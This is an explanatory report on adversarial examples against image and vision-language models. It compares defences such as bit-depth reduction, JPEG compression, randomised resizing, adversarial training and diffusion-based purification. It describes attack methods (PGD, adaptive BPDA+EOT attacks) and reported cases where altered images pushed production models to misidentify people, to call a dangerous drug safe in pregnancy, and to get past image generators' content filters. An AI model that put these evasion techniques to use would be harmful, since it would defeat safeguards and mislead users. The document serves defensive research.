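# Input preprocessing and adversarial training as defences against adversarial inputs

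## Adversarial inputs and the four ways to defend against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. In the textbook case, someone adds faint noise to a photograph of a dog. People still see a dog, but the model reports a cat with high confidence. The problem is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it back to work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's, independently found an effective way to compute such inputs, and Szegedy's group showed that it works on deep networks for image classification. Researchers have since produced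 adversarial examples for speech recognition, video, text, malware detection and network intrusion detection.

Anyone who runs a model that accepts inputs from strangers can defend it against adversarial inputs in four broad ways. They can transform each input before it reaches the model, in the hope of removing the attack (input preprocessing). They can train the model on attacked inputs until it withstands them (adversarial training). They can try to detect attacked inputs and reject them. Or they can use a method that proves, for each input, that no change up to a given size could alter the prediction. Preprocessing and adversarial training compete most directly, because both let the system answer every query and neither provides a proof.

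### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker the model is robust against. It covers what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

An untargeted attacker tries to cause any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker tries to cause a particular one, such as making a face-recognition system identify one person as a specific other person. Targeted attacks are usually harder.

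The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the threat model allows the attacker to make. For images, the usual budget limits the change to each pixel separately. A digital image stores the brightness of each colour channel in a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8, about 3% of the range. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the whole image and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of its largest entry. Other budgets limit the overall length of the change (the ℓ2 norm) or the number of pixels that differ (ℓ0).

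The cap is a crude substitute for requiring that the correct answer stay the same. Without it, an attacker could paint over the dog. But a few black and white stickers on a stop sign change some pixels by far more than 8/255, and drivers still see a stop sign. For network traffic or program files, an input within the cap may not be usable, because the altered file still has to run. A good result at ε = 8/255 is therefore only weak evidence that a defence works against stickers, and no evidence that it works against malware.

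Attackers are grouped by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the defence and the model, including its weights. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not the defence, like someone who has downloaded a public model and does not realise that the operator has put a filter in front of it. (Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" more loosely, for any partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights.) A black-box attacker can only send queries or guess. An attacker who cannot see the target at all can still use a transfer attack, which means computing the change on another model, the surrogate, and submitting the result to the target. This works surprisingly often. One explanation, supported by several papers in the NIST survey, is that different models learn decision boundaries that partly coincide.

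Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that defenders should plan for the transfer attacker. They reason that companies guard their weights and that limiting the rate of queries stops most black-box attacks, whereas a transfer attack contacts the target only once, to deliver the finished input. That seems right for many commercial systems but not all. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries according to Vassilev and colleagues, so a rate limit has to be fairly tight to help. Testing against the white-box attacker is also useful even where one is unlikely to appear, because it shows the worst case and the result does not depend on secrecy.

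Secrecy does have some value, and Fenaux and colleagues measured it. They ran nine transfer attacks against 163 defended and undefended image classifiers, and varied whether the surrogate was itself defended. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, undefended targets lost on average 49.2 points more accuracy to attacks from undefended surrogates than to attacks from even the most effective defended surrogate. Defended targets lost more accuracy to attacks from defended surrogates, though only 4.6 points more for the least effective of these. An attacker therefore gains from learning whether the target has a defence. The gain against a defended target is modest, and few operators would want to rely on keeping the defence's existence secret.

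Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs nobody has attacked. Robust accuracy is its accuracy on attacked inputs under a stated threat model, and it can never exceed clean accuracy if the attacker is free to leave an input alone. Defences tend to lower clean accuracy in order to raise robust accuracy, and the loss of clean accuracy is measured in percentage points. Among the models that Fenaux and colleagues collected, the undefended ones averaged 94.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the defended ones 87.7%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the averages were 75.8% and 71.7%. These gaps only roughly indicate how much clean accuracy a defence loses, because they compare different sets of models rather than the same model with and without a defence.

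Measured robust accuracy, unlike clean accuracy, is an upper bound. Testers cannot try every change within the budget, so they measure accuracy only under the attacks they run, and a better attack could lower the figure. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks in the papers that introduced them, then failed against stronger ones.

### Why small changes add up

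In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, the simplest kind of classifier, to show why a change as small as 3% per pixel can matter.

Take a CIFAR-10 image. It has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels each, which makes 3,072 inputs, and suppose that each has been scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b

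A positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "not dog". The attacker may shift each input by at most ε and wants the score to rise as far as possible. The best choice is to raise every input whose weight is positive and lower every input whose weight is negative, each by the full ε. Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight, all with the same sign, and the total shift is

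ε × 3,072 × (average weight size).

With ε = 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.01, this comes to 0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. Changing one pixel value alone moves the score by about 0.0003.

Whether 0.96 is a large shift depends on how far apart the model's scores are. If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, a shift of that size can raise the model's probability of "dog" for an image from 38% to 62%.

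Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each input moves up or down by ε with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel. With all weights at 0.01, the typical shift is then ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller than the attacker's. This is why a model can handle grainy camera images well and still fail under attack. The attack works because the signs of its changes match the signs of the weights, and much of preprocessing is meant to break that match.

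The effect also grows with the size of the input. ImageNet models commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 inputs, 49 times as many. Models with more inputs usually have smaller weights, but if the weights shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, the possible shift still grows sevenfold. Even at half the budget (4/255, the usual value for ImageNet), it reaches about 3.4.

A deep network is not linear, but over small distances it often behaves as if it were, so the same argument applies with the gradient in place of the weights. The argument explains how small changes accumulate, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that people ignore. Vassilev and colleagues mention one possible explanation, which is that these patterns do help to predict the label in the training data but do not match what human vision relies on.

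### How attackers compute the change

In the linear model, the attacker can work out the best change directly from the weights. In a network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by the full ε in that direction in a single step. This is quick but imprecise, because the gradient changes along the way.

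Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. Do the same for values outside the valid brightness range.
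5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line, where L is the loss, y the correct label and Π the operation of pulling the image back inside the budget:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

A targeted attacker replaces y with the label they want and moves the input in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the model, which takes little compute for a single image but a lot when a defender runs PGD on millions of images during training. PGD also needs a useful gradient, so if a defence hides the gradient without fixing the weakness, PGD fails and the model looks safer than it is. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which is designed against the whole system, including its defence.

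AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks on a model. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and one uses only queries to the model. AutoAttack counts the model as wrong on any image on which at least one attack succeeds. It needs no manual tuning, which makes results from different papers comparable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses it with ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

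### Attacks on deployed systems

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest recent evidence that attackers have reason to use adversarial examples in practice. Sceptics could reasonably doubt this while adversarial examples were a laboratory subject, as they were for most of their history. The paper tests production vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. These models now check facts on social networks, compare products and moderate content, and their users assume that the model sees the same picture as they do. The title refers to attacks that break this assumption, in which the model gives an honest answer about the wrong image and so lends its authority to the attacker's falsehood.

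The researchers had no access to the commercial models' weights, so they computed their changes with ordinary PGD on publicly available image encoders, mostly at a budget of 8/255. They then submitted the altered images to GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and others. They chose an existing algorithm because they wanted a lower bound on what an attacker can do.

The identity test used photographs of ten public figures, each altered in nine ways so that a model would mistake the person for each of the other nine. Grok 4.2 named the intended person in 54.4% of the 90 cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 48.9%, Llama 4 Maverick in 35.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.2%. All four failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, which supports the point that untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 do not appear in these figures because they decline to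 identify people, a policy that happens to protect against this attack better than any model's perception did.

The second large test was of the content filters in three image generators, which refused every request to redraw ten explicit pictures. After the researchers altered the pictures so that a model would mistake them for harmless toys, the generators accepted 70% to 100% of the requests, depending on the generator and the kind of toy, and the drawings kept the explicit content. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the part of the system that accepts or refuses requests relies on the image's internal representation, which the attack had shifted, while the part that draws follows the visible content, which had hardly changed.

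The paper's headline range of 22% to 100% combines results from two tests of different tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro named a particular wrong person 22% of the time, while the 100% comes from one image generator with one kind of target. Smaller tests gave similar results. When shown an altered photograph of an acne drug that causes birth defects, five of six models told the user in all five attempts that it was safe to take during pregnancy. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning.

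These attacks have limits. Images with prominent text were harder to attack, probably because the models read text well, and the drug photograph needed a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. The changes can be visible at high resolution. A model that gives long answers may reveal the attack by naming what it has mistaken the image for. The researchers also picked their source and target images by hand, but a real attacker can do the same, and can test many variants in private before using one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a defence that stops 95% of attempts may therefore still not be enough. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, 14 variants give the attacker a better than even chance of at least one success.

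There is much less evidence that criminals use computed perturbations. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing gradients. Face-recognition fraud looks similar, with attackers using masks, wigs and deepfakes. A defender should probably expect crude changes first, and robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 does not measure resistance to them.

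### Where each defence acts and what it needs

The four defences act at different stages, from building the model to producing its answer. Defenders are often not in a position to use some of them, however effective they are.

| Route | Where it acts | What the defender needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preprocess | Between the incoming input and the model, on every query | Control over the inputs; little computation for a simple filter, a great deal for a generative model |
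| Train | Before deployment | Training data, the weights, and several times the usual training computation |
| Detect | Beside the model, on every query | Access to the inputs and sometimes to the model's internal activity; a plan for what to do with rejected inputs |
| Certify | Around the model at prediction time, or on the finished weights | Many predictions for each input, or the weights and a costly mathematical analysis |

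A company that rents a model through an API has neither the model's weights nor its training data. It can preprocess inputs and run a detector that looks only at those inputs, but it must rely on the supplier for adversarial training. A company that trains its own model and ships it inside a camera can use adversarial training, but may not be able to run heavy computation on every image.

Certification appears twice in the table because it covers two different techniques. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common prediction. A theorem guarantees that this prediction stays the same for any input within a certain distance of the original. Formal verification analyses the network itself, much as engineers verify a circuit, but is difficult to apply to large networks.

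Defenders can also combine these approaches. A denoising model in front of an ordinary classifier is a preprocessor, but applying randomised smoothing to the pair makes it part of a certified defence. Feature squeezing, which reduces an image's colour depth or smooths the image, can clean an input. It can also detect adversarial inputs if the defender compares the model's predictions before and after squeezing.

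### Other ways of sorting the defences

Papers differ in how they classify defences and in what they mean by the same terms. Fenaux and colleagues separate provable defences from empirical ones, which work in tests but carry no guarantee, and then divide the empirical ones into robust training, detection and input purification. These categories closely match the four routes, but Fenaux and colleagues use "purification" for preprocessing in general, while other authors use it only for cleaning inputs with a generative model.

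*SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that picks a defence for each input to a network intrusion detector. It groups the ten candidate defences into adversarial training, other changes to the training process, robust network design and input preprocessing. The first three all alter the model before deployment, so they belong to the training route, although only adversarial training trains on attacks in the strict sense. The list omits certified defences and detection, though the paper's introduction includes detection in place of robust design. The four categories therefore cover only two of the four routes, training and preprocessing. The omissions make some sense for a system that has to return an answer for every input quickly.

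NIST's taxonomy of March 2025 groups defences by a different criterion, whether they have held up. Vassilev and colleagues name three classes that have proven resilient against adversarial examples: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. They do not include input preprocessing or detection, and they regard detection as about as hard as building a robust model. This is a serious reason not to rely on a filter, because the list reflects a decade in which researchers broke many defences. However, the judgement concerns attackers who know the defence, so it leaves open how much a filter helps against those who do not. Adversarial training and smoothing also reduce clean accuracy, and formal verification requires heavy computation.

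NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on November 9, 2026, and is taking comments until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions as well as giving answers, and on how to mitigate them. It also adds a separate index of these attacks. The March 2025 edition remains NIST's latest final text on the subject until the new one is complete.

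## Fixed and random input transformations

The simplest preprocessors are ordinary image operations such as rounding, blurring, compressing and resizing. If h is the model and g the operation, the system outputs h(g(x)) for an image x instead of h(x). The defender wants g to undo enough of the attack to restore the right answer while keeping the image recognisable to the model. A fixed transformation always produces the same result for a given image, while a random one can vary with each query, so an attacker cannot know in advance exactly what the model will receive.

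Fixed and random transformations can both disrupt the match between the signs of the attacker's changes and the signs of the model's weights, by erasing the changes or moving them out of alignment with the weights.

### Bit-depth reduction

Reducing each colour channel from the usual 8 bits to 3 leaves 8 brightness levels instead of 256. The simplest method divides the range into 8 bins of 32 levels each (0–31, 32–63 and so on) and replaces every value with the middle of its bin.

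Suppose an attacker with a budget of 8 levels raises a pixel from 130 to 138. Both values lie in the bin 128–159, so both become 144 and the change disappears. But if the attacker raises a pixel from 156 to 164, the value crosses into the next bin. The model receives 176 instead of 144, so the change grows from 8 to 32.

These two cases balance out. If pixel values are spread evenly, raising all of them by 8 pushes a quarter of them over a rounding boundary. Those pixels move by 32 and the rest don't move, so the average change is still 8. In the linear model of the previous section, the attack would shift the score about as much as before. Rounding also adds its own error, which acts like random noise. This noise can move an image back across the model's decision boundary if the attack has pushed it only just past.

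The results of Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, fit this picture. They tested bit-depth reduction and smoothing against attackers who knew the model but not the defence. On ImageNet, reducing images to 4 bits left accuracy at 5% under the fast gradient sign method and 4% under its iterative version, both of which push every pixel in the harmful direction. Against the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, accuracy rose from 10% or less to over 80%. (Their rounding rule places the levels for 3 bits about 36 apart instead of 32, but the two example pixels behave the same way.)

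Bit-depth reduction works best on images that need few brightness levels. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so Xu and colleagues could reduce them to one bit per pixel and lose only 0.1 percentage points of clean accuracy. If an attacker brightens a nearly black pixel by 30% of the range, the reduction rounds it back to black. This raised accuracy under one strong attack from 0% to 100%.

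An attacker who knows the bins can concentrate on pixels near a boundary, where a small change moves a pixel into the next bin. Xu and colleagues describe an extreme case with one-bit images, where the attacker sets every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51 of full brightness. People see a uniform grey square, but the model receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Xu and colleagues therefore do not recommend a squeezer as a defence by itself, and mainly use squeezing to detect attacks.

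### Median smoothing

A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. If a 3 × 3 window holds 120, 121, 119, 122, 255, 120, 118, 121 and 123, the filter replaces the central value of 255 with 121. To set the result freely, an attacker must control five of the nine pixels.

This makes the filter effective against attacks that change a few pixels a lot. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a 2 × 2 filter raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack of this type from 0% to 85%, while 4-bit rounding raised it to only 38% or 67%, depending on the attacker's target. Accuracy with the filter was much lower when the attacker changed every pixel slightly, at 22% under the fast gradient sign method and 28% under the iterative version. The filter can't remove a change that shifts every pixel in a window equally, because the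 median shifts by the same amount.

### JPEG compression

JPEG, the standard format for photographs, discards detail that people barely notice. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *Shield*, describe four main steps:

1. Convert the red, green and blue channels into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Shrink the colour channels, because eyes are less sensitive to detail in colour.
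3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and express each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to a fine checkerboard.
4. Divide the amount of each pattern by a step size and round to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, and they all grow as the quality setting falls.

Step 4 is much like bit-depth reduction applied to patterns instead of pixels. With the usual table for brightness, the rounding step at quality 75 is 8 for the flat pattern and 50 for the finest one. At quality 20, these rise to 40 and 248.

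Suppose an attack changes each of the 64 brightness values in a block by 8. The conversion preserves the overall size of a change, so the amounts of the 64 patterns also change by about 8 on average. In a patch of clear sky, the amount of the finest pattern is almost 0. The attack raises that amount to about 8, which rounds back to 0 at quality 75. A change of 8 in the flat pattern survives because it is a full rounding step. JPEG therefore removes the fine-grained part of an attack and keeps much of the coarse part.

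*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) concludes that this loss of fine detail is the main reason compression helps. The benefit depends on how fine-grained the attack is. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, caution that perturbations that look like fine noise to people often have a substantial coarse component, which blurring reveals.

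Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested whether JPEG compression could reverse an attack. Image classifiers learn from photographs that were JPEG files, and an attack probably moves an image away from anything JPEG would produce, so compressing it again might move it back. On ImageNet, an adversarial change of 1/255 cut the average probability of the model's original answer from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compression at quality 75 raised it to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression made almost no difference. They also took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked image. The images stayed adversarial, so the effect of JPEG compression didn't come only from adding noise of a certain size.

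The benefit of JPEG compression also depends on the type of attack. Das and colleagues found that compression at quality 100, which discards almost nothing, raised accuracy under DeepFool, another smallest-change attack, from 9.8% to 74.4%. Under the fast gradient sign method at 4/255, accuracy rose from 18.4% to 44.0% at quality 100 and 55.8% at quality 20. Many early successes of preprocessing were against attacks that stopped as soon as the label flipped, and almost any disturbance undoes such attacks.

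### Total variance minimisation and image quilting

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, proposed two heavier methods that rebuild the image.

Total variance minimisation first drops a random half of the pixel values. It then looks for the smoothest image z that still agrees with the values it kept, by minimising

(squared difference between z and x at the kept values) + λ · TV(z)

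where TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A larger λ gives a smoother image. Small changes disappear from plain backgrounds, because keeping them would increase the second term without matching anything large in the first. Real texture consists of differences between neighbours as well, so the method also flattens grass, fur and fabric.

Image quilting builds a new picture from patches of other photographs. The defender collects a million clean patches of 5 × 5 pixels. For each patch of the incoming image, the algorithm finds the ten most similar clean patches, picks one at random and joins it to its neighbours along the least visible seam. The finished picture contains no pixels that the attacker altered, although the attacker still influences which patches the algorithm picks. It also loses any detail that the clean patches lack, and Guo and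 colleagues report that quilting severely reduced accuracy on clean images when the model had not trained on quilted ones.

### Random resizing and padding

Some transformations move the adversarial perturbation but leave its values nearly intact. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarge a 299 × 299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then place it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame filled with zeros. This allows 12,528 arrangements.

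Shifting an adversarial image by one pixel can undo much of an attack's effect. A 330-pixel image has four possible positions in a 331-pixel frame. Xie and colleagues let the attacker prepare for three of them, and the defence used the fourth. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the Inception-v3 network's accuracy was 0.8% on the three known positions and 70.2% on the fourth. Attacks that take many steps produce changes that closely fit one exact alignment of pixels and network. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, so its changes fit less closely and survive the shift better. Against that method, with perturbations of 10/255, random resizing and padding raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%.

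Changing brightness or contrast does much less, probably because it leaves the pattern of signs intact. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reports that such changes undid fewer than 5% of fast gradient sign and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG undid up to 80–90% of iterative attacks, but none undid every attack.

The Barrage of Random Transforms, a later defence, used more randomness. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes it as picking several operations from ten groups, including JPEG compression, swirling, zooming and added noise, and applying them in random order with random settings.

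### Choosing the strength

| Transformation | What the defender sets | Common values | What stronger settings destroy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bit-depth reduction | Bits per colour channel | 3 to 5 | Gradual shading, faint contrasts |
| Median smoothing | Window size | 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 | Thin lines, small text |
| JPEG | Quality, from 1 to 100 | 75, or 10 to 50 for a stronger effect | Texture, colour detail |
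| Total variance minimisation | Share of pixel values dropped; λ | 0.5; 0.03 | Texture, small objects |
| Image quilting | Patch size; size of the database; number of candidates | 5 × 5; 1,000,000; 1 or 10 | Detail that the database lacks |
| Random resizing and padding | Range of sizes; size of the frame | 299 to 330; 331 | The scale and position the model expects |

The range of useful quantisation levels can be narrow. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, tested a refinement of bit-depth reduction called Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which rounds each pixel and passes the rounding error on to neighbours it has not yet processed. They placed it in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, with an attack budget of 3/255. Without a defence, accuracy was 94.9% on clean images and 0% under PGD. With 20 levels per channel, clean accuracy was unchanged, but accuracy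 under attack was only 7.9%. Three levels gave 91.7% on clean images and 87.8% under attack, while two levels cut clean accuracy to 27.5%.

Plain Gaussian blur did about as well in the same test, with 90.8% and 88.6%. Dithering helped more against an attack built to survive preprocessing, where three-level dithering followed by blur kept 79.6%, compared with 69.7% for blur alone. Belousov and colleagues call the attacker in these tests white-box, but it is grey-box in this report's terms because it knew only the model, not the transformation.

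*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found an even sharper threshold for images optimised to trigger a backdoor in a vision-language model. The attack succeeded 98.9% of the time with 6 bits and 82.0% with 5. With 4 bits, it never succeeded until the attacker took the rounding into account. The threshold depends on how large the attacker's changes are, so a defender cannot use such a result to choose the right setting. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) argues that stronger compression can also help an attacker by reducing the distance between an image and the nearest decision boundary.

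### The 2018 results on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues ran the best-known early test of these methods. They compared random cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction to 3 bits, JPEG compression at quality 75, total variance minimisation and quilting on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 network and four attacks. In the first experiment, the attacker knew the network but not the transformation, and the network had been trained on ordinary images. Averaging predictions over 30 random crops gave the right answer for 40–60% of attacked images, compared with 30–40% for total variance minimisation and quilting. The upper limit was the network's 76% accuracy on clean images.

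The transformation caused some of those errors, because the network had not been trained on quilted photographs. Guo and colleagues therefore trained new networks on transformed images and tested them on the same attacked images. All the transformations then worked much better as defences, and quilting withstood 80–90% of the attacks.

But retraining had changed two things. The new networks could classify transformed images, and they were no longer the network on which the attacker had computed the changes. Guo and colleagues then let the attacker use the retrained networks, still without knowledge of the transformation. At comparable attack strength, quilting's accuracy was 64–66% against attacks computed on the old network and 31–40% against attacks computed on the new one, so a large part of the apparent gain came from the attacker targeting the wrong network. The paper's headline claim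 reflects the same gap, with its best defence stopping 60% of strong grey-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks.

They also compared their defences with an adversarially trained network. It scored only 1.8% under DeepFool, while cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting scored 35–45%. But that network had been trained only on single-step attacks, and it beat all three transformations against those, so the comparison provides little evidence about training with PGD.

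Guo and colleagues expected total variance minimisation and quilting to remain effective because both are random and neither has a usable gradient. They considered JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction weaker because these methods are deterministic. Attackers soon found ways around both the randomness and the lack of a usable gradient.

### Why defenders liked these methods, and where they use them now

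Simple transformations take little computing time. Das and colleagues compressed 50,000 ImageNet images in 107 seconds on a desktop computer, or about 2 milliseconds each. Most transformations also work in front of any image model without access to its weights, and a defender can add one to an existing defence in an afternoon. Xie and colleagues put random resizing and padding in front of an adversarially trained network and came second of 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition, with a score of 0.924. The same kind of network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. Kurakin and colleagues, who organised the competition, report that the winning team also cleaned its inputs. They take this as evidence that preprocessing can work against black-box attackers, though it fails against those who know about it. Guo and colleagues and Das and colleagues got their best results from networks retrained on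 transformed images, so the promise of "no retraining" held only in part.

The case for defences that leave the model unchanged has become stronger as more products share a few large pretrained models. Belousov and colleagues point out that one frozen image encoder may serve many tasks, and that retraining it inside a vision-language model can break the link between its image and text representations. *PDA* (2026), which proposes a text-based defence for vision-language models, reports that JPEG compression alone raised accuracy under attack from 0.25 to 0.51 on one benchmark and from 0.45 to 0.68 on another. Adding the paper's own defence raised accuracy to 0.61 and 0.77.

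Researchers now also test these filters on AI agents. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) attacks agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and uses an altered image to influence which item they select. JPEG at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate against one model from about 93% to 21.6%, but an attacker who accounted for JPEG raised it to 53.3%. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested JPEG at qualities 10 to 95, bit depths of 2 to 7 and various amounts of noise on a shopping agent. Their attacker could change a product photo by up to 64/255 and designed the changes to survive the compression and rescaling common on the web. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% of the agent's decisions correct, but the best setting that lowered clean accuracy by at most 3 points kept 40.0% correct.

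How well input transformations protect robots depends on the kind of attack. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a printed-style patch that makes a robot fail its task. At JPEG quality 75 or above, the patch still succeeded 75–100% of the time in two of four task groups. At quality of about 50 or below, it succeeded at most 12% of the time in three of the four. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a diffusion model to create an attack that is not limited to small pixel changes. JPEG, bit-depth reduction and noise all had little effect on it.

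Many defenders still use settings from the first papers. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) compares its method with 3-bit reduction and JPEG at quality 75, the settings Guo and colleagues used. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) tests Xie and colleagues' range of 299 to 331 pixels on vision-language models, then resizes the result to the model's input size. These settings suited the image classifiers of 2017, and defenders would do better to choose their own by testing on their own images.

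A deployed system may already compress or resize its inputs for other reasons, but usually too gently to count as a defence. *PrivMark* (2026) tested both operations on perturbations that people add to their own photographs to stop a model from revealing private information. Shrinking the image to 0.9 times its size left 96% of the perturbation's effect, and JPEG compression at quality 90 left 84%. Compression at quality 50, which visibly degrades the picture, left about half.

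## Cleaning inputs with generative models

Image quilting rebuilds a picture from patches of other photographs. A purifier does something similar with a generative model, which is trained on many ordinary images to produce new ones like them. The purifier replaces the input with a similar image that is probable under the model, and the classifier receives only the replacement. This defence relies on attacked images being improbable. Faint noise whose signs match a classifier's weights hardly ever occurs in real photographs, so a good model of photographs should not reproduce it.

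In the basic version, the defender trains the purifier only on ordinary images, so one purifier can protect several classifiers and is not specific to any particular attack.

### Defense-GAN and PixelDefend

The first well-known purifiers date from 2017 and 2018. Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. For an input x, the defence searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and passes G(z) to the classifier. This removes any detail the generator cannot produce, whether it is attack noise or part of the real image. PixelDefend uses an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. It replaces each pixel in turn with the most probable value close to the original.

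Neither PixelDefend nor Defense-GAN's approach held up well under attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists PixelDefend at 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9% under attack with a budget of 8/255. The attack was BPDA+EOT, which replaces the purifier with a simple stand-in when computing gradients (BPDA) and averages the gradients over several random runs (EOT). Nie and colleagues also tested newer GANs on an eyeglasses classifier for photographs of faces, with a budget of 16/255. Searching for z, the GAN input used to recreate the image, as Defense-GAN does, gave 10.8% accuracy under attack, while training a network to predict z directly gave 75.0%. They attribute the weak results of earlier purifiers to a lack of randomness and to shortcomings in the generative models, such as GANs' failure to cover some kinds of image.

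### How DiffPure works

Nie and colleagues' DiffPure method uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Such a model can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure instead starts from the suspect image, adds a moderate amount of noise, and uses the model to remove it.

The first stage takes a single calculation:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise

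The noise is an independent random number for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution. The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises from 0 to 1,000, so t sets the balance between image and noise. In its main CIFAR-10 test, DiffPure stops adding noise at t = 100. With the usual noise schedule, ᾱ_t is then about 0.90, which gives 0.95 · x + 0.32 · noise for pixel values between −1 and 1. On the scale from 0 to 255, the noise has a standard deviation of about 41, five times the maximum change of 8 that the attacker can make to each pixel value.

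This noise masks the attacker's changes, so the denoiser may remove them along with everything else that does not look like a photograph. The noise does not cancel the attack, because random noise has much less effect on the score. In the linear model of the first section, the attack shifted the score by 0.96, while random noise five times as large would typically shift it by only about 0.09.

The second stage goes back from t to 0 one step at a time:

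x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂(x_t, t) ) + σ_t · z

Here ε̂(x_t, t) is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t, and α_t is the factor for a single step (ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors up to t). Each step subtracts a small part of the estimated noise and adds some fresh noise, σ_t · z, but the total noise still falls. The network learned to estimate noise by minimising the squared difference between its estimates and known noise added to clean images.

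### Choosing the noise level

The denoiser works well only on images that are noisy enough, so adding too little noise leaves the attack in place. Too much noise destroys the image's content, which the denoiser replaces with something plausible but wrong. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a CIFAR-10 dog that is still classified correctly after purification at t = 60 but is classified as a frog at t = 100, although the two purified images look almost the same.

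Nie and colleagues proved two theorems about this choice. The first shows that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as both receive more noise. The second limits how far the purified image can be from the clean original:

distance ≤ (size of the attack) + (two terms that grow with t)

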